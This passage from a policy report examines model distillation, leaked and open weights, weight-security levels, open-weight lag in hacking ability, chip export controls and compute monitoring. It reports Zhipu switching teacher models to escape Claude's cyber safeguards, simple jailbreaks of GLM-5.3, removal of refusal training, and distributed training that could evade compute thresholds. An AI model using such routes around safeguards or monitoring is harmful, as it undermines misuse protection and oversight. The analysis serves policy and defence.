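Distillation may still be useful despite Microsoft's result. Microsoft avoided it because it thinks copied abilities make a poor foundation for long RL runs, but it concedes that they are "faster to acquire". Its model also didn't reach the frontier, since Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's best model. A company with fewer chips or less experience might have fallen further behind without a teacher model.

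On this evidence, distillation is more likely to save a competent developer time than to account for most of what its model can do. The official's claim that it is the main reason is unproven. But saving time matters a great deal to a rival only a few months behind.

### Copying a dangerous skill

The general gap between the two countries is weak evidence of who gains dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with both. This is plausible for hacking but harder to assess for biology, where a student may still lack the necessary facts or measurements. Anthropic has not published enough detail for others to check the claim.

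The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. A commercial model may refuse a dangerous request, and its developer may watch for misuse. The student will refuse only if its own developer trains it to. Once a company publishes the student's weights, nobody can monitor how people use them.

Anthropic alleges that one campaign targeted hacking skills directly. It says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges, collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. If Anthropic is right, some of the post-training know-how behind GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from competitors' models.

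Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards made its answers less useful. It switched to the two other models because it judged their safeguards weaker. Safeguards against misuse can therefore also protect against distillation, but only to the extent that other companies' models have them too.

### Checking customers and hiding the reasoning

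A developer can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by not selling access to it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. For models it does sell access to, Anthropic has to distinguish distillers from other customers.

Wildeford and Bearman propose identity checks for customers, especially high-volume buyers, like those banks must run on their clients. Anthropic already requires proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Such checks make large campaigns more expensive, but they can't recover transcripts a vendor has already sold. Toner warns that stricter screening would also block some legitimate customers.

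The other defence is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the full reasoning is sent in encrypted form, and that the newest models reject a conversation if someone has changed the text before the reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

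That is a large reduction, but it may leave enough to be useful. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, Alibaba's 151 million would become 1.5 to 15 million, still at least 1,500 times the size of the s1 dataset. The student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so hiding the reasoning protects only part of what a customer can copy. The defences have also forced some developers to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business.

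If only one company defends its model, distillers may move to a competitor's, as happened with Zhipu. American laboratories already share some evidence under a 2015 law on cybersecurity information. Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing in case it breaches antitrust law, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation.

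Chip controls affect distillation less directly because it can take little compute. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 80 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.24% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining compute. One server with eight H100s could do it in about three months. Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction needs advanced chips, which would make chip controls useful here too, but this example needs only eight. A follower needs far more chips to pretrain its base model and for any large RL run that uses the teacher's tasks and grades, so chip controls would mainly limit what it can do before and after copying.

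### The proposed law

Existing American law is poorly suited to dealing with distillation. Fortune (2026) notes that export controls don't cover it. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) adds that prosecutors can rarely reach people in China under the computer-fraud law, and that a trade-secrets case would have to link particular outputs to a rival's abilities.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would add export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that distil American models without permission. It had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was urging Congress to pass it. Reports from July conflict on whether the House of Representatives had passed it. 虎嗅网 wrote on 10 July that it had, but 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported on 29 July only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved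 it without objection.

Critics of the bill object that it relies heavily on whether a company broke a developer's terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between developers and can change at any time. They would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The bill would also create a public list of offenders, possibly based on little more than AI companies' claims, so critics want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation. Both changes would help protect academic researchers and open-source developers who use distillation for ordinary work.

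Sanctions might not deter a determined developer either. The US government put Zhipu on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude on a large scale 17 months later. The listing was for different conduct, though, and stronger financial sanctions might have more effect on companies such as Alibaba that do a lot of business abroad. They would have little effect on a small group with no foreign business to lose, which may need only a few thousand answers to improve an open-weight model at one narrow task.

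## What does an actor gain from leaked or openly released model weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights has all of its capabilities, whereas distillation copies only some of them. The weights combine the results of all the data, compute, algorithms and know-how that went into training. Because they are files, copying them costs almost nothing, and the developer can't recall the copies. Outsiders get them when the developer publishes them or somebody leaks or steals them.

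### A trillion parameters on one server

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, 141 per chip. That is enough to hold the whole model, with 128 gigabytes left for processing text. Downloading the weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $580 a day.

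Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model of about this size, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though it marks the estimate as speculative. The same eight chips, working at 40% of their top speed, would need about 150 years to do that much computation. If the model uses 50 billion parameters on each token, writing a million tokens takes about 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 150 million of the training compute.

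Storing each parameter in one byte loses little accuracy. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American evaluators downloaded the weights, ran the one-byte version on rented H200s and newer chips, and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests. Some open-weight models are larger than the one in the example. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, so it would need three such servers at one byte per parameter. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

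### Two leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another.

Others built on LLaMA within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, which they made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Several university groups published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, to respect Meta's licence, but anyone with a leaked copy could add the two together and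 get a working chatbot. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, built on Llama 2, and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The customer had received only a compressed version, but hobbyists converted it back into a format they could train further and soon shared fine-tuned variants and larger models built from copies of its layers.

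In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders before the leak, so the leaker probably didn't need to break into anything. Neither model was the most capable of its time, so the leaks are limited evidence of how much harm a stolen frontier model could do. But they show that after a leak, a developer has days at most before it permanently loses control of the files.

### RAND's five security levels

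*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used standard for protecting weights. It lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
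|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

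Nevo, Lahav and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. They thought reaching the top security level would take new research and help from government security agencies.

Large files help defenders because they take longer to steal. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold its weights to one megabyte per second, copying out the 1,000-gigabyte model takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and it didn't promise to stop a state operation aimed specifically at the company. That puts its goal at around SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, which uses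 RAND's levels directly, recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Both companies were describing goals, which are weaker evidence of security than an outside inspection.

A theft of this size is realistic. Toner told the Senate that hackers had taken four terabytes from Mercor, the training-data supplier. That is four times the size of the example model's weights. Mercor's security may have been much weaker than a frontier developer's, but suppliers and customers sometimes hold valuable files too, as Mistral's case shows.

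### How far behind open-weight models are

A small group doesn't need to steal a model if one it can download is good enough. A thief's advantage over someone who downloads a model depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of ability. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases varied without a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3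 95.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if its score was not significantly worse than the closed model's. When it required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight one, and the length of task closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, which implies a lag of about 4.4 months.

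These figures understate the lag. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public test of fixing software bugs, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. These comparisons also exclude the leading companies' unreleased models, so a thief who reached a company's internal systems might gain more than the measured lag suggests.

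### Hacking

Open models could lag behind closed ones by more or less in a particular dangerous ability than they do in general. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with older closed models implies a lag of about six months in general ability but only four in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, and the seven-month estimate comes from long simulated attacks. AISI has more confidence in the short tasks because it has only a few simulations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which came out later.

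| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, best open-weight model each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
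| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Even a short lag can hide a large difference in what models can do, because some abilities appear suddenly. In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The most capable models gained full control of the program for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

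Open-weight models soon improved on that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compares it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the general public. Both models can build a complete exploit on their own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests had similar results. GLM-5.3 took security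 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

In the months before GLM-5.3, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A lag of a few months therefore helps defenders if somebody fixes the flaws and users install the updates in time.

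### Biology

There is no comparable figure for biological weapons. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were right.

General science tests suggest that the gap in knowledge between open-weight and closed models is small. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test of biology, chemistry and physics, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91% and the closed Mythos Preview 93%. Both scores are near the maximum, so the test no longer separates strong models well. Open-weight models may lag further in skills that would help someone at a laboratory bench. Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at judging from photographs how much of a piece of furniture someone had assembled, a skill at least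 loosely related to spotting a mistake in an experiment. For a group planning a biological attack, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models may matter less than the closed model's safeguards.

### Safeguards after release

A company that runs its own model can screen requests, ban users and fix weaknesses as they emerge. It loses these options once it publishes the weights. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which further training can remove. CAISI therefore treats its tests of refusals as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

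Safeguards on open-weight models are often weak even before anyone alters them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request was framed as a technical task. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Leaving dangerous material out of training is harder to undo, but Constantin reported that it had only a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

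### What the weights leave out

Weights don't show an actor how to make the next model. They reveal the network's design, but not the training text, the RL environments or the failed experiments. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the usual definition of open-source AI. Someone who steals a model today will therefore have an outdated one within months, unless they can steal a newer one or improve it themselves.

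Improving a leaked or openly released model takes staff and chips. A rival developer has both, and could use a stolen base model to skip pretraining and go straight to RL, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 from its own GLM-5.2. It could also train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, without the limits that a company puts on its customers. For a rival three months behind, stealing the weights of the best public model would save about three months, or more if the model speeds up the rival's own research. A small group would mostly use the model as it is, perhaps after fine-tuning it for one task.

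Having the weights also doesn't give an actor the computers to run many copies. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack. Using that many on each of 10,000 company networks would take the example model about 10^23 FLOP, or at least a year on the eight-chip server. A successful gang could afford to buy the same computation as a service. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one such run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so 10,000 runs would cost $460,000 or about $12,000. But a commercial host can see what its customers are doing and cut them off. An attacker who needs secrecy has to use their own chips or rent them without attracting attention, and the number of chips they can get then limits how many targets they can attack at once.

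### Should developers publish weights?

Open release has large benefits, and AISI, which has no product to sell, lists many of them. Users can keep their data on their own computers, adapt a model to their needs, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of projects that large companies had little reason to pursue, such as speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases offline.

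The dispute is mainly about models that are good at hacking. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just the organisations that a few closed-model companies select. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar case in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and he says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

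Papadatos is more convincing where defenders are slow. The Firefox attacks worked because users had not yet received fixes that existed, and giving every defender the same model would not have delivered the updates sooner. Delangue's point is stronger for defenders who can act on what a model finds, including the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software. The case for open release is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that explains how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't supply a vaccine, whereas a model that finds a software flaw can often write the fix.

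A release also matters less if an equally capable model is already public. The important decisions are therefore the few about whether to be the first to publish a new dangerous ability, and a single developer can make such a decision for everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's two-week delay gave selected security partners a head start, but two weeks is very little time to repair software across an economy. A delay of several months would inconvenience ordinary users somewhat but give defenders far more time.

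Governments have so far mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models covers only closed models. An American ban would not have bound Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models anyone in the United States can download.

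## Do controls on chips hold back developers in practice?

The United States can limit the chips that Z.ai and Moonshot use to train a model, though it can't stop them from publishing it. Governments have tried harder to control chips than any other input to AI, so there are now four years of evidence on how well these controls work.

### Few companies can make advanced chips

An advanced AI chip requires lithography machines to print its circuits, a factory that can use them, and very fast memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading processors, including Nvidia's, and only Samsung and Intel come close. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make even moderately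 advanced processors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. New competitors would take years to develop the same skills and equipment, so the United States and a few allies can restrict the whole supply by regulating a handful of companies.

### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply. In January 2025, President Biden's administration wrote a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but President Trump's administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Commerce began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after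 which China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by ending the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In November, it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

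### Smuggling

Smugglers often buy servers through a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer, then ship them to China. Reselling the chips is legal there, and in 2024 reporters found more than 70 dealers.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's. The figure combines two estimates. The first, with a median of about 530,000, starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, with a median of about 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

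Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total, and neither has been resolved. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, but have identified only $510 million worth as reaching China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the rest went.

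Trade statistics give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Rented and home-made chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent American chips in another country legally. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold this kind of access to Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent.

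How much Western computing capacity Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented Western capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million inside China, so the rented share might be about 700,000. That is only a rough guess, because the two totals come from different methods and may cover different dates. As a check, ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the AI services China runs and got 2.8 million, but acknowledges that this second estimate involved much more guesswork.

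China's own chips add less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and says that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Even with the leaks, the controls seem to have left China with far fewer chips than the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the processors it makes with Google, equal to 2 million H100s. That is three times Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

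But China has enough chips for a very large training run. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in training, or 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days. A run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. The smuggled chips alone could support four such runs at once if one company had them all, but they are scattered. One dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. The controls therefore work mainly by making computing scarce and expensive for everyone in China, which leaves each developer with less for its largest runs.

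Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls, so it is uncertain whether the controls have slowed them. Their models trail American ones by only months, even though China has about a seventh as much computing capacity, so either the controls have had a modest effect on the quality of their best models or other advantages have made up for it. The controls could also backfire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls push the rival to develop its own chips sooner, while lax ones let it keep evading them.

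### The rule of 19 November

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre already has the chips and later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. The bureau will decide each application individually, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves.

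It also adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there if they meet the reporting conditions. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

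"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832 and the limit is about 750 H100s. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, Cornelißen (2026) also puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one.

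At the rate used above, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro on those chips would take just over a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. But the same chips could complete an RL run like R1-Zero's, which takes 100,000 chip-hours, in less than six days. The rule therefore mainly restricts companies that train large base models, and has little effect on those that improve existing ones.

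### The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two of China's best-known developers expected to release their next models late, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

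Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Cornelißen says that Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027. He cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

A longer gap between releases would put Moonshot further behind the closed frontier even if each new model were as good as expected. If each model were about two months behind at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, Moonshot's best model would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with one a year. The lag for open-weight models as a whole would grow less if other developers released theirs in between.

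### Separating chips from distillation

The earlier delay is better evidence about distillation than about the chip rule. Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.5 in the same month that the rule took effect, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February while they applied for licences, so the rule is very unlikely to have delayed most of the model's training.

The remote access rule might have had some effect before its deadline, because providers knew it was coming. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported the plan. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Both are consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, though rental prices also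 fall for other reasons.

The evidence about distillation is thin too, since it comes from one unnamed person, who called the safeguards only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's current model, and an increase that large can cause ordinary engineering problems. The forecast of a longer release interval for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which the rule doesn't impose. Chinese companies also have a reason to emphasise the damage while BIS accepts public comments on the rule, until 19 January, though they might equally want to play it down to investors.

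Distillation and computing also partly substitute for each other, which makes it hard to divide a delay between them. Training on a stronger model's answers can let a developer skip a long RL run, so a developer that can no longer collect those answers needs more chips just as the new rule makes them harder to rent. Losing both could therefore cause a longer delay than the sum of the delays from losing each one alone. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot looked for other models to distill when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

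The next few months may help separate the two causes. Chinese developers face much the same safeguards against distillation but rent different amounts of computing abroad. If those that rent a lot fall behind after February while those with chips at home don't, the rule is the likely reason. If both groups slow down equally, the safeguards are a better explanation.

Z.ai has meanwhile found another way to keep releasing models. On 23 November it brought out GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the share of active parameters and the amount of training text stayed the same, the smaller size would cut training compute to between a quarter and two fifths of what those larger models need. That is about the saving from a year of algorithmic progress at the commonly cited threefold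 rate, and it would partly make up for a shortage of chips.

However, Z.ai made this comparison itself, and a parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. Z.ai also doesn't seem to regard the new design as a full replacement for size, since it is still building a model with 3 trillion parameters. An American developer that worked out the same design could use it on a much larger model.

### How many chips an inspector has to find

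Export controls apply when someone sells or rents out a chip. A government that wanted to limit training itself, including at home or under a treaty, would have to find out where large runs were taking place. How hard that is depends on the number of chips:

chips = training compute / (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips, and one of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, the larger run draws about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A power company would notice this, and satellites could photograph the building. The smaller run draws about 0.4 megawatts and fits in 40 ordinary servers, so it could be in the basement of an office block or among thousands of other machines in a commercial data centre. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer.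 Over a year, the larger run takes about 8,000 chips.

Monitoring is therefore practical for the largest runs, but it gets much harder as better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs.

### Training spread over many sites

Even a very large training run might escape notice if its developer divided it among many small sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them in one place. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine results with the others only occasionally, so the sites exchange far less data.

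In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a wealthy developer training a model across many sites, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI. In the simulation, the developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. Exceeding the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about $31 million of hardware. Exceeding California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take $3.8 billion, because the method becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows. The larger run would produce a model only about as good as one trained conventionally with a fifth of the compute.

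These results extrapolate far beyond real experiments. The largest published run of this kind trained a model with 73 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than California's threshold. Most of the efficiency estimates come from models with at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulation also assumes the developer has plenty of training text and up to two years to finish without getting caught.

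A government or a large company could train in secret on this scale, though few would currently want to pay the extra cost. A small group couldn't afford it. The finding matters more if limits are strict, because wealthy developers would then have a reason to hide their training. Rahman considers four countermeasures worthwhile.

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against non-state actors | Effectiveness against states |
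|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

Spreading a run over many sites makes some controls more effective. The developer needs more chips in total, so more of them could show up as missing from a registry. It also needs more people to install and maintain the chips, any of whom might report the run. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests similar rewards for reporting secret training runs. Setting a limit on memory as well as speed would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Investigators could also track spending, since few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars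 on chips unnoticed. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help.

### Controls built into the hardware

Many proposals would use the chips themselves to help enforce controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, checking developers' claims about how they use them, or restricting that use, and rates how close each mechanism is to working. Some need no change to the chip. Several have versions at different stages of development, and the table gives examples.

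| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip that count FLOP, verifiable records of a training run, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

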